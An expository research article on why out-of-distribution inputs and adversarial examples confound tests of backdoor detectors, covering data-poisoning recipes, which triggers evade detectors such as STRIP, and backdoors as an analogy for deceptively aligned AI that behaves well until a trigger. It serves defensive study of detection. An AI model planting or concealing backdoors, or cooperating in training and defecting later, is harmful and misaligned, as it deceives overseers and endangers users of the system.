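# Out-of-distribution and adversarial inputs as confounders in tests of backdoor detectors

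## Backdoors, detectors and how detectors are scored

A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants in a machine-learning model during training and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the model works as its owner expects. For example, a traffic-sign classifier with a backdoor might classify every sign correctly except stop signs with a certain sticker, which it classifies as speed limits. Backdoor detectors look for backdoors either by checking inputs as they arrive or by examining the model itself. Researchers usually test a detector by measuring how well it separates inputs that carry the trigger from ordinary ones. The results are hard to interpret because a detector can also raise an alarm over images unlike anything in the training data, or images that someone has altered slightly to exploit weaknesses common to all networks,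 even when the model has no backdoor.

### How an attacker plants a backdoor

Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning, which means slipping altered, mislabelled examples into the training data. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) opened the field with *BadNets*. They considered a user who pays an outside company to train a network, or downloads a finished one, and checks its accuracy on held-out images before accepting it. The attacker therefore needs the network to be accurate on clean images as well as wrong on triggered ones. The user normally fixes the architecture, so the attacker cannot add a second network that recognises the trigger and overrides the first network's answer. Training on the poisoned data has to produce a single set of weights that does both jobs.

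CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, frog and truck. It has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels. Suppose an attacker picks 500 of the training images, or 1%, blends a faint copy of one fixed picture into each, and labels all 500 as class 0, airplane. Someone then trains a network on the whole training set in the ordinary way. The 500 images have little in common except the blended picture and the label, so the easiest way for the network to fit them is to associate the two. None of the other 49,500 images contains the picture, and learning this extra rule barely lowers accuracy.

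The blending recipe comes from Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*. For an image x and a pattern k, the triggered image is

α·k + (1 − α)·x,

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how visible the pattern is. A common choice is a Hello Kitty cartoon at α = 0.2. Every colour value then moves a fifth of the way towards the cartoon, which is at most 51 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

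The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class, the output the attacker wants (here, airplane). Careful testers exclude images that already belong to that class, which leaves 9,000 of the CIFAR-10 test images. For this attack at 1% poisoning, *Supplementary Material of “BackdoorBench”* (Wu, Chen and colleagues) reports an attack success rate of 94.9%, with 93.8% accuracy on clean images. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that tests many attacks against many defences, reports 93.7% accuracy for the same architecture after normal training, so a user who checks only accuracy would not notice the backdoor. The success rate falls to 56% with 50 poisoned images instead of 500, and rises to 99.9% with 5,000.

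Chen and colleagues also measured the success rate with a wrong key, which is how often inputs carrying some other pattern are classified as the target class. Later work often omits this measure. For a well-made backdoor, the rate should be zero. This matters because a model that assigns any odd-looking image to the target class has a less specific fault than the one the attacker meant to plant.

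A success rate of 94.9% also means that about 460 of the 9,000 triggered test images fail to activate the backdoor. Whether a detector should flag these images depends on the definition of a false positive. Here, a false positive is an alarm on an input without an *active* backdoor, so the detector should not flag them.

### What triggers do to an image

Trigger families differ in how they change the picture, and a detector that works on one family can fail on another.

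A patch trigger overwrites a few pixels. The standard version on CIFAR-10 is a pure white square, 3 by 3 pixels, in the bottom right corner. A blended trigger, as in the example above, changes the whole image slightly in a fixed way. The warping attack WaNet bends the image slightly with a fixed distortion instead of adding a pattern. Its attacker also controls the training process, to make sure that only this distortion activates the backdoor. Other triggers vary by input. SSBA uses an auto-encoder (a network that compresses and rebuilds images) to hide a short string in each image, so the change in pixels is different every time. The input-aware attack trains a trigger generator alongside the model.

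Some triggers can occur in an input that nobody has modified. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, built backdoors with such triggers, for example a certain name in a film review, and called them semantic backdoors. In language models, triggers can be even less specific. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, tested one model that answers with a hostile sentence when the user's biography indicates a software engineer, and another that does so when the prompt contains a short tag.

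Published success rates for the same backdoor family depend on the set-up. For WaNet on CIFAR-10, *Prompting the Unseen* (2024) reports 98.7%, while Wu and colleagues got 89.7% with a similar network and 10% poisoning. Most of the evidence on detectors also comes from easier test settings. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Only about 20% of the papers used the much larger ImageNet-1K, and most evaluations relied on simple visible patches.

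### Input-level detectors and model scanners

An input-level detector checks inputs one at a time while the model is in use. It has access to the model and usually to a trusted set, a small collection of inputs on which the model is assumed to behave normally. The detector scores each input, and the defender flags those whose score passes a threshold. It is an error to flag an input that does not activate a backdoor, or to let through one that does.

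A model scanner classifies a whole model as clean or backdoored, typically before deployment. It receives the model and often a few clean images, but no triggered ones. It can err by flagging a clean model or passing a backdoored one. Neural Cleanse, probably the best-known scanner, searches for a small image change that would make the model assign inputs from every other class to one class, and reports a backdoor if it finds one. When Wu and colleagues repeated their experiments with five random seeds, Neural Cleanse's detection step succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

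The difference affects how much evidence a test provides. A thousand images run through one backdoored network provide a thousand trials of an input-level detector, but the network counts as only one trial of a scanner. Estimating how often a scanner flags clean models therefore requires many clean models.

Input-level detectors rely on a few main signals.

The most general detectors measure distance in activation space. The defender records the model's internal activations on trusted inputs, fits a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to them, and scores each new input by its Mahalanobis distance, which is how far its activations lie from the centre relative to the spread of the trusted activations. This works for text as well as images.

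Other detectors alter the input and check whether the prediction changes. STRIP blends the incoming image with many clean ones (100 in the tests by Keenan and colleagues) and flags it if the predictions vary too little. A clean image of a frog should produce different predictions when blended with a truck and with a ship, whereas an image with a strong trigger keeps producing the backdoor's target class, such as "airplane". TeCo applies several kinds of corruption, such as blur or noise, at increasing strength, and flags images whose prediction withstands some kinds much better than others.

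The method of Keenan and colleagues uses a third signal, shared dependence on parameters. It shifts the network's weights by small random amounts around their trained values about 2,000 times. Each time, it records the loss, which measures how badly the shifted network fits its original answer, for the new input and for each trusted one. If the network relies on the same weights for a new airplane image as for trusted airplane images, their losses rise and fall together. For a frog image containing the trigger, the network relies partly on other weights, so the correlation is weaker. Keenan and colleagues present this as a form of mechanistic anomaly detection, which means flagging outputs that a model produced by different internal mechanisms from those it uses on a trusted set.

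Their comparison shows how much the trigger family matters. They scored defences from 0 to 1, rewarding blocked attacks and penalising lost accuracy. A defence that does nothing gets 0.5. On CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning, STRIP scored 0.975 against a visible local trigger optimised to activate chosen neurons, 0.79 against the blended pattern, and exactly 0.50 against WaNet. These scores used the best threshold for each case, which a real defender could not have picked because they would have no triggered examples. A plausible reason for the WaNet result is that its slight warp is lost when the image is blended with another, so the prediction varies as it would for a clean image.

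### Out-of-distribution inputs and adversarial examples

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different distribution than the one the model was trained on. SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, is a common source of OOD inputs for a CIFAR-10 network. The network has no class for house numbers but still assigns each photograph to one of its ten classes. An input can be OOD without anyone having tampered with it or the network. How different an input must be to count as OOD is a matter of convention. House numbers clearly qualify for a CIFAR-10 network, but a poor camera's photograph of a frog, which is one of the ten classes, is a borderline case.

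An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, by optimisation against a trained model, to make that model err. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, so a frog may be classified as a deer or a truck. A targeted attack aims for one chosen wrong class, such as airplane. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change allowed to any colour value in a pixel. A typical budget is 8/255, or eight steps on the scale from 0 to 255 for each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image. The blended trigger described above can change a value by up to 51 steps, so a "faint" change in the backdoor literature can be much larger than one in the adversarial-example literature. The standard way to find the perturbation is projected gradient descent (PGD), a step-by-step search that stays within the budget.

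Backdoors and adversarial examples differ in origin. An attacker trains a backdoor into a model, whereas an adversarial example exploits a weakness already present in a finished model that nobody has sabotaged. Gu and colleagues distinguished their own attack from adversarial inputs on this ground, describing the latter as "bugs in non-malicious models".

Backdoors and adversarial inputs can have very similar effects. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point to universal adversarial perturbations, single patterns that push almost any image into a chosen class without any change to the model. A pixel-pattern backdoor does the same, but the attacker has to alter the model first. They also say that in both cases the attacker adds a feature to the input that the model treats as evidence for a class, and that the cases differ in whether the attacker found that feature in the model or put it there.

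Whether an input is a backdoor trigger or an adversarial example therefore depends on the model's history, and the input alone may not reveal it. A frog with a faint overlay that a network labels "airplane" could be either. Retraining without the poisoned data would tell them apart in the running example. In *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), a clean CIFAR-10 network gave the attacker's label to only 0.8% of images with a blended trigger, while backdoored networks gave it to more than 99%. Adversarial examples would remain after retraining, because ordinary training also leaves a network vulnerable to them. A backdoored network thus has both problems, and an attacker can aim an adversarial perturbation at the backdoor's target class.

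### False positive rate and AUROC

The false positive rate of an input-level detector is the share it flags of the inputs that do not activate a backdoor. For a scanner, it is the share of clean models that the scanner flags as backdoored. Both rates depend on the threshold. Keenan and colleagues suggest that a defender could set the threshold to flag, for instance, 5% of the trusted set.

Xian, Wang and colleagues, in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*, worked out how reliable a threshold chosen this way is. A finite trusted set may be unrepresentative by chance, so their rule adds a safety margin of √(ln(2/δ)/2n), where n is the number of trusted inputs and δ is the accepted risk that the false-alarm rate exceeds the promised limit. With 1,000 inputs and a 5% risk, the margin is 4.3 percentage points. To promise at most 5% false alarms, the defender must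 then use a threshold that only about 0.7% of the trusted inputs exceed. The proof assumes that later inputs come from the same distribution as the trusted ones.

AUROC avoids the choice of threshold. It is the chance that a random positive (a triggered input, say) scores higher than a random negative, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Because it averages over all negatives, it can hide a group on which the detector does badly. Suppose a detector produces these scores, and the defender flags everything above 0.65:

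| Images | Number | Scores | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered | 100 | all between 0.7 and 0.8 | 100 |
| Daylight, no trigger | 950 | all below 0.6 | 0 |
| Night, no trigger | 50 | 40 above 0.8, 10 below 0.6 | 40 |

Each triggered image outscores 960 of the 1,000 images without a trigger, so the AUROC is 0.96. The overall false positive rate is 4%. Despite these good overall figures, the detector flags 80% of the night images and scores the flagged ones above every triggered image. With only daylight images in the test, the AUROC would have been 1 and the false positive rate zero. If half the images without a trigger had been night scenes, as they might be for a roadside camera in winter, the same detector and threshold would have had an AUROC of 0.60 and a false positive rate of 40%.

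## Why separating triggered from clean inputs does not show that a backdoor was detected

Most published tests include nothing like the night images that lowered the detector's score in the last example. They compare clean images from the model's training distribution with copies that carry the trigger. A triggered image activates the backdoor, but it also differs from a clean one in its pixels, in the activations it produces and in the model's answer. Any of these differences can be enough to separate the two groups, so a high score does not show which one the detector responds to.

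### What the usual test compares

Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers from 2018 to 2025, all but two of them from nine leading security and machine-learning conferences. For each paper, they recorded the datasets, model architectures, attacks, poisoning rates and metrics, whether performance was measured without an attack, and whether the paper tested an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and adjusts the attack to evade it. They did not record whether it included tests on out-of-distribution inputs or on adversarial examples without the trigger, and none of their eleven recommendations includes such a test. Some researchers may have run one anyway. But the reviewers were looking for gaps in how defences are evaluated, and if they did not think to record this test, it is probably not standard practice.

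The tests that Abad and colleagues recorded leave the question open. About 58% of the defences were tested against an adaptive attacker, but such an attacker tries to get triggered inputs past the defence, so the test measures missed attacks, not false alarms. Most papers do not discuss what the defence does to a model without a backdoor. One paper tested under distribution shift, but it proposed a theoretical framework against poisoning and tried no specific attack. Abad and colleagues used adversarial perturbations in their own experiments, but only as the trigger of an attack called AdvDoor, so they count as inputs the defence should flag.

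Relying on simple, visible triggers makes this problem worse. When the trigger is a visible pattern that clean images never contain, it is hard to rule out that a detector is only responding to unusual pixels. Only 9 of the 183 papers reported any measure of how stealthy the attack was.

### Five differences between triggered and clean images

In the running example, a frog image with the blended cartoon differs from a clean frog image in five ways. The table compares these two images with a photograph of a house number and a frog image that has an adversarial perturbation aimed at the target class, "airplane".

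| Property | Clean frog (ordinary) | House number (OOD) | Frog perturbed towards "airplane" (adversarial) | Frog with the cartoon (triggered) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual pixels | No | Yes | Slightly | Yes |
| Unusual activations | No | Usually | Usually | Usually |
| Prediction contradicts the content | Rarely | Always | Yes | Yes |
| Prediction is the target class | Rarely | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
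| Prediction comes from the planted mechanism | No | Normally not | Disputed | Yes |

These are typical cases. A warping trigger leaves the image looking almost natural, and an untargeted adversarial example is only sometimes classified as the target class.

The properties can also occur separately. Roughly 460 triggered test images have the unusual pixels but do not produce the planted behaviour. The network assigns nearly all of the 1,000 clean airplane images in the test set to the target class, and these images have none of the other four properties.

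A detector can score highly without detecting a backdoor. For the white-square patch trigger, a program that checks whether the nine corner pixels are pure white would separate triggered from clean images almost perfectly without running the network. The program would flag the same images if someone replaced the backdoored network with a clean one, on which the square has no effect.

The other program flags every image that the network classifies as an airplane, including every image on which the backdoor is active. It also flags about 1,000 of the 10,000 clean test images, nearly all of them real airplanes. A triggered image therefore scores higher than 90% of the clean ones and ties with the remaining 10%. With ties counted as half, the AUROC is 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95.

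Both programs use information that a defender doesn't have in advance: the trigger or the target class. But a practical detector can respond to the same differences between triggered and clean inputs without that information. For example, Mahalanobis distance rises when activations are unusual, whatever the cause.

A detector that responds to the planted mechanism and one that responds to unusual pixels could both reach an AUROC of 0.99 on the usual test, so the score is weak evidence for either explanation over the other. The score is still useful because it suggests that the detector will catch this trigger as long as the other inputs resemble the clean images in the test. It is a poor basis for predicting how the detector will perform with a different trigger or different inputs.

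### A test in which the prompt gave the answer away

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) encountered this problem with text in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. Their "quirky" models answer correctly if the prompt contains the name Alice and follow a faulty rule if it contains the name Bob, so "Bob" works much like a trigger. They fitted detectors to easy questions with Alice's name, then tested whether the detectors could pick out the Bob prompts among harder questions. In the original version of the data, every normal prompt contained "Alice" and every abnormal one contained "Bob", so a detector could score well by responding only to the absence of "Alice", whether or not the model was using the faulty rule.

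To remove this shortcut, Johnston and colleagues made up 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted prompts used four of the Alice-like names, and the test prompts used twelve other names of each kind, so unfamiliar names were equally common among normal and abnormal prompts. They compared the two versions using Mahalanobis distance on the activations of the language model Mistral 7B. With more names, detection was worse or no better on every dataset except modular addition, and often much worse. This fits their suspicion that the earlier scores came partly from the names, but it is not conclusive, because a model trained on 32 names may have learned the faulty rule differently.

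In the same experiments, the Mahalanobis detector for Mistral had an average AUROC of 0.83 on questions where the faulty rule happens to give the correct answer, and 0.79 on questions where it gives a wrong one. If the detector had relied on wrong answers, it should have done better on the second group, so it was probably responding to something else.

The other result concerns modular addition, one of the datasets on which Mistral failed to learn the quirk. The model's answers hardly depended on the name, but a detector that measures how isolated an input's activations are from the trusted ones separated the two kinds of prompt with an AUROC of 0.999. The model may have processed the prompts differently internally without much effect on its answers, or the detector may have picked up only the difference in names. Either way, the near-perfect score does not show that the detector identified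 when the model was following the faulty rule.

### How the detector's claim decides what counts as an error

Johnston and colleagues were testing mechanistic anomaly detection, which has a broader aim than backdoor detection. The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of finding information that a model has internally but does not report. The main example is a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault that holds a diamond. Normally the diamond appears on camera because it is in the vault. If a thief swaps it for a fake, the model may predict the same picture for a different reason, and a detector should flag that prediction.

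Let f(x) be a number that describes the model's output on input x, such as how strongly it predicts that the diamond will appear safe. On a set of normal inputs, f varies around its average, E[f]. For a new input x*, the question is how much of the deviation f(x*) − E[f] comes from the same causes that explain the variation on normal inputs. The Alignment Research Center distinguishes this question from whether x* itself is strange, since a model may process an innocuous input anomalously or an outlier normally.

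Erik Jenner and co-authors, in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, turn the idea into a task with three parts:

- a function, usually a neural network, whose behaviour the detector monitors;
- a distribution of trusted inputs, on which the function's behaviour counts as normal by assumption;
- a distribution of untrusted inputs, each of which the detector must classify as normal or anomalous.

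While building the detector, the defender has the function and a sample of trusted inputs, and may also have untrusted inputs without knowing which are anomalous. Jenner and co-authors say that "anomalous mechanism" has no generally accepted formal definition, and that finding one is arguably the biggest part of the problem. For now, researchers rely on examples where it seems clear whether the mechanism is anomalous.

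Backdoors are one such example, and adversarial examples are another. Jenner and co-authors list detecting adversarial examples among the existing benchmarks for the task. Keenan and colleagues similarly treat detecting backdoors, adversarial attacks and learned shortcuts as special cases of one problem, and they consider it an advantage of their method that it can also flag adversarial and OOD images.

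Whether an alarm is correct therefore depends on what the detector is supposed to find. If a method is meant to detect backdoors, an adversarial image of a frog without the trigger is a negative, and so is an image of a house number. (The adversarial frog is a harder case if the perturbation activates the backdoor.) If the method is meant to detect anomalous mechanisms of any kind, the adversarial frog is a positive, but the house number could be either a positive or a negative. The network may be applying its usual edge and shape detectors to an unusual picture, or it may be doing something it never does with photographs of frogs and trucks. Deciding which description is right requires a definition of "anomalous mechanism".

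The choice of labels can change a detector's AUROC a great deal. Suppose a detector scores 100 adversarial images highest, 100 triggered images next and 900 clean images lowest. Its AUROC is 1 as a general anomaly detector, where adversarial and triggered images both count as positives. As a backdoor detector, where only triggered images count as positives, its AUROC is 0.90, and it falls to 0 if the adversarial images are the only negatives. A paper that presents its method as a backdoor detector but counts alarms on adversarial images as a bonus is using both sets of labels.

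### A game in which the trigger looks ordinary

One way to remove the unusual-input explanation is to make the triggered input look like any other. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, did this in a mathematical game between an attacker and a defender. Inputs are strings of bits, and all functions come from an agreed class and output 0 or 1. The game has four steps:

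1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f.
2. Chance picks the trigger, x*, from D. Here the trigger is a whole input, not a pattern that the attacker adds to one.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f*. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a small share τ of inputs from D.
4. The defender receives, with equal probability, either f and a fresh random input from D, or f* and x*, and has to decide which. The defender sees the full description of the function and can look up its answers on other random inputs.

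The random choice in step 2 is necessary. An attacker who could choose the trigger could take two functions that agree almost everywhere and use either as the original, and the defender could not tell which one the attacker had used.

The random choice of x* also prevents a defender from winning by spotting odd inputs. Suppose a defender looks only at the input and flags a share r of all inputs from D. Because x* comes from D too, the defender flags it with probability r. The chance of a correct decision is therefore ½(1 − r) + ½r = ½, whatever rule the defender uses.

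A defender who also uses the function can do better. The strategy is to predict what the original function would have answered on the given input, and to raise an alarm if the given function answers differently. To make the prediction, the defender learns a new function from a small sample of the given function's answers, repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. Each sample contains at most about 1/(5τ) inputs, few enough that it will probably include none on which f and f* disagree. Christiano and colleagues proved that, with unlimited computing time, the best possible chance of winning is

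max(½, 1 − Θ(dτ)).

Here d is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way, and Θ means "up to a constant factor". The defender is almost sure to win if the backdoored function differs from the original on far fewer than one in d inputs.

This strategy flags an input when the model's prediction contradicts the expected answer, which also happens with adversarial examples and ordinary mistakes. The game hardly penalises these false alarms, because every negative is a random draw from D and few of those are hard to predict. The game therefore removes out-of-distribution inputs as a confounder but does not test a detector on adversarial ones.

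Christiano and colleagues found a defence for decision trees that uses the computation itself. A decision tree tests one bit of the input after another until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. An attacker who wants to change the answer for very few inputs needs a long path, so the defender flags any input that ends at an unusually deep leaf. If inputs are uniformly random, a leaf at depth k receives a share 2⁻ᵏ of them, so a tree with s leaves sends at most s·2⁻ᵏ of its inputs to depth k or beyond, and false alarms are rare. This comes closer to detecting the planted mechanism, but it still only detects a rarely used path, which an honest tree may also have for a rare case. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, the approach does not extend to general Boolean circuits, because an attacker can hide a backdoor in one so well that no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing.

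Standard image benchmarks break the game's rule about the trigger. They use triggers that clean photographs do not contain, such as a blended cartoon or a pure white square that is always in the same corner, so a defender can win by looking only at the input. Semantic triggers, such as a name in a film review, come closer to following the rule.

### Why an alarm on anything odd is not enough

A defender might object that the cause of an alarm hardly matters. A network that classifies a house number as an airplane is wrong whether or not anyone tampered with it, and its operator would want to know. The Alignment Research Center accepts a version of this argument when the aim is to catch a deceptive system, saying it may be acceptable simply to flag OOD situations and apply extra oversight to them. Johnston and colleagues also think imperfect anomaly detectors may be useful where the stakes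 are low.

The objection is reasonable when odd inputs are rare and easy to check, but often they are neither. Suppose a service processes a million images a day, of which 100 carry a trigger and 2% are unusual for harmless reasons, such as bad weather or a new camera. A detector that flags both groups raises 20,100 alarms a day, and only one in 201 is an attack. An operator who has to dismiss 200 harmless alarms for every real one may well dismiss the real one too. *MAD Agenda*, a set of research notes on mechanistic anomaly detection, argues that for AI systems in general, a method that flags a large share of behaviour as suspicious is not acceptable, because very many inputs in deployment differ somewhat from the training data.

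False alarms can also block useful behaviour. In the vault example, if the training data contains no robberies and the AI later devises a new way to stop a robber, the diamond stays safe for a reason that never occurred in training. The Alignment Research Center warns that a detector might flag this just as it would flag tampering with the cameras. Shutting the system down after each alarm can also be unsafe, since people may depend on it for something important.

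Each cause also calls for a different response. If the alarm comes from a backdoor, the operator should stop using the model, find out who supplied it or its training data, and check what else it has processed. If it comes from an adversarial attack, the operator needs to find whoever is sending the inputs or train a more robust model, since replacing the model with another ordinarily trained one would achieve little. If it comes from a new camera, the operator should collect images from that camera and recalibrate the detector. An operator whose detector cannot tell these cases apart may discard a sound model, or blame the camera and keep using a backdoored model.

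The objection is weakest where researchers use backdoors as stand-ins for deceptive behaviour. Keenan and colleagues study backdoors partly because nobody can reliably obtain models that deceive in natural settings. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares a backdoored model to a deceptively aligned AI system, which would behave well during training to get the chance to behave uncooperatively later. The trigger corresponds to an input on which the system stops cooperating.

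Such an input can look normal. One example in *MAD Agenda* is a model that behaves well unless the year is 2027, and a date is ordinary text. The output can look normal too, as with the fake diamond. There could then be no unusual input, visibly wrong answer or fixed target class, and only the model's internal processing would reveal the deception. A detector that got its benchmark score by picking up cartoon overlays would have no such cue to pick up.

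Unusual inputs are still relevant to deception. The Alignment Research Center describes the inputs that set off a deceptive system as out-of-distribution, because they contain clues that training is over. But such a clue may be subtle, while harmless inputs in deployment can differ from the training data in much more obvious ways.

Backdoors are also an imperfect stand-in for deception because a poisoned model practises the bad behaviour during training, whereas a deceptive system might first show it in deployment. Jenner and co-authors therefore suggest that detecting adversarial examples might be a better test than detecting backdoors. Adversarial images count as positives for researchers who want to detect deception, but in a test of a backdoor detector they are negatives unless they activate the backdoor.

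## Distribution shift as a source of alarms

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a defender uses to fit or calibrate a detector and the data the detector receives in use. Most input-level detectors use a trusted set to define "normal", and a thousand trusted images cannot include every kind of harmless input. Whether a shifted input causes a false alarm depends on what the detector measures.

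### What can shift, and what a detector should tolerate

A network trained on CIFAR-10 can receive new content, such as a house number, or familiar content in a new style, such as a frog photographed at night, through fog or with a cheap camera. It can also receive harder examples of the same task, such as a frog half hidden by leaves. For a language model, a harder example might be a question about an obscure town instead of a capital. The mix of classes can also change. A camera moved from a pond to an airfield records more airplanes, though each picture is ordinary.

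None of these inputs should cause a backdoor alarm unless it happens to activate the backdoor, but some false alarms do more harm than others. A backdoor detector has to tolerate new styles and harder examples, because the model is supposed to handle them and often gets them right, so flagging them blocks useful answers. The model has no right answer to give for new content, and the operator may well want a warning. That warning should come from a separate detector for OOD inputs, so that nobody mistakes it for evidence of sabotage.

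Sometimes the trigger is itself a change of style. Fu, Veldanda and colleagues trained a traffic-sign classifier whose trigger was the Gotham photo filter, which alters the whole picture (*Detecting Backdoors in Neural Networks Using Novel Feature-Based Anomaly Detection*, 2020). A detector that ignored all changes of style would miss this backdoor.

### Why Mahalanobis distance confuses a shift with a trigger

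The squared Mahalanobis distance of an input is

d² = (h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ),

where h is the list of activations that the input produces at some layer, μ is the average of those activations over the trusted set, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much they vary and how they vary together. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ makes a displacement count for less in directions where trusted inputs vary a lot, and for more where they hardly vary.

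Suppose a layer has only two activations, which are uncorrelated and average zero on trusted images. The first follows scene brightness and has variance 4, and the second has variance 1. The formula then becomes d² = h₁²/4 + h₂².

| Image | Activations | d² | Score if the defender knew the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical frog | (0, 0) | 0 | −9 |
| Frog at night, no trigger | (6, 0) | 9 | −9 |
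| Frog with the trigger | (0, 3) | 9 | 9 |

The night image has moved along the first axis and the triggered image along the second, but both get the same score. If the trusted activations are Gaussian, 5% of trusted images have a d² above 5.99, so a defender who accepts a 5% false alarm rate flags both. A darker scene at (8, 0) would score 16 and rank above the triggered image.

The last column of the table uses a formula from Xian and colleagues, who asked what the best possible detector would be in a simplified case: Gaussian clean data, a linear classifier, and a trigger that adds a fixed vector γ to every input. With the clean average at zero, the best score rises with

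hᵀΣ⁻¹h − (h − γ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − γ),

which is the squared distance from the clean average minus the squared distance from the average triggered input. With γ = (0, 3), the night image scores exactly as low as a typical frog. In the simplified case the defender can work out γ from the classifier. For a deep network nobody knows how to do this reliably, so the practical detector of Xian and colleagues keeps only the first term, which is the Mahalanobis distance.

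The test's null hypothesis is that an input comes from the clean distribution. The alternative is only that it does not, because the defender does not know how triggered inputs are distributed. A night image also comes from outside the clean distribution, so rejecting the null hypothesis is statistically correct even though the resulting backdoor alarm is false.

Real layers have hundreds of activations, so a covariance matrix estimated from 1,000 images is hard to invert reliably. Xian and colleagues therefore use shrinkage, replacing Σ with a weighted average of Σ and a matrix that has the same variance in every direction. This stabilises the calculation but loses some directional information. With equal weights, the variances in the example become 3.25 and 1.75, so the night image scores 11.1 and the triggered image only 5.1.

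### Detectors that blend, corrupt or brighten the input

Shift also affects STRIP, TeCo and SCALE-UP, which alter the input instead of measuring activations. *IBD-PSC* (2024) proposes a newer input-level detector and uses all three as baselines. The effects described here follow from how the methods work, but their size would have to be measured.

STRIP blends an input with other images and raises an alarm when the prediction stays nearly constant across the blends. A bold, simple picture, such as a large dark digit on a white wall, can dominate the blends and keep the prediction constant without any trigger. A foggy photograph adds little to each blend, so the predictions follow the other images and vary widely. Distribution shift can therefore raise or lower STRIP's false positive rate.

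TeCo flags an image when its label withstands some corruptions much better than others. A sharp photograph of a frog might keep its label up to about the same moderate strength of blur, noise and brightening. If the photograph is already blurred, a little more blur may change the label, while strong brightening does not. Corrupted images without a trigger are therefore a particular risk for TeCo, because its test relies on images arriving uncorrupted.

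*SCALE-UP* (2023) multiplies all pixel values by factors such as 3, 5 and 7, caps them at 255, and measures how often the prediction stays the same. The prediction for a triggered image tends to persist, while an ordinary photograph washes out as many of its values reach 255. Very dark or overexposed photographs could cause false alarms because their predictions may well stay the same even without a trigger. A night photograph with no value above 20 reaches only 220 even when multiplied by 11, so the result is a brighter picture of the same scene. An overexposed photograph is already nearly all white, so multiplication changes little.

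Some published false positive rates for STRIP don't cover these cases. *SecurityNet* (2023) reports a rate of 0.0% on models for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, measured on a subset of the test set. *Prompt Backdoors in Visual Prompt Learning* (2023) sets STRIP's threshold to reject 1% of 2,000 clean inputs, then evaluates it on another 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered inputs. Such a test checks whether the threshold carries over to more images of the same kind, but it doesn't estimate the false positive rate on images that differ, such as those taken at night.

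### Quirky language models: easy questions, then hard ones

The research group EleutherAI deliberately built a distribution shift into its early experiments with "quirky" models, which Johnston and colleagues later wrote up. These models answer reliably for Alice-like names and use a fallible rule for Bob-like ones.

EleutherAI fine-tuned the language model Mistral 7B on twelve sets of questions and dropped two because the model did not become quirky enough on them. It ranked each set's questions by difficulty, then took the trusted data from the easiest quarter and the test data, with unseen names, from the hardest quarter. In the Population set, for example, the model has to judge whether a city has more than a given number of inhabitants, and questions about smaller cities count as harder.

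Among detectors with only the trusted data, the best used Mahalanobis distance on the model's activations and reached an average AUROC of 0.87. Others could also use the whole batch of test questions, without labels showing which were anomalous. The best of these reached 0.94 with a score called quantum entropy, which rescales the activations by the trusted covariance, finds the direction in which the test batch varies most, and gives extra weight to displacement in that direction. In the two-dimensional example, a batch with many triggered images would vary unusually along the second axis, so the score would partly recover the direction the defender lacked.

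The averages combine near-perfect results with poor ones:

| Questions | Mahalanobis distance, trusted data only | Quantum entropy, with test batch |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| NLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Sentiment (whether a text is positive) | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| Hemisphere (where a city lies) | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Population and four kinds of arithmetic | 1.00 | 1.00 |

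A test batch may help less in practice. EleutherAI notes that Bob has a single strategy, so the batch contains many examples of the same anomaly. If every anomaly were of a new type, a detector would have no shared direction to find.

EleutherAI plotted the layer-16 activations for Population along their principal components, the directions of greatest variation, and the plot looks much like the two-dimensional example. The first component clearly separates normal from anomalous questions. The second largely separates the easy trusted questions from the hard normal ones, and EleutherAI suggests it may track the logarithm of the city's population. The anomaly and the shift therefore lie in different directions, but a Mahalanobis score adds up the deviations along both. The same kind of plot for Sentiment shows neither separation.

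Population's AUROC of 1.00 is compatible with a very high false positive rate, because the AUROC compares Bob's hard questions with Alice's hard questions, and both have shifted. Suppose the easy questions score below 10, Alice's hard questions between 20 and 30, and Bob's between 40 and 50. The AUROC is 1, yet a threshold of 10, chosen on the easy questions, flags all of Alice's hard questions, which the model answers normally. The experiments show that an anomaly can stand out among equally shifted inputs. Measuring how many false alarms the shift causes would require fixing a threshold on the trusted data and applying it to the hard questions.

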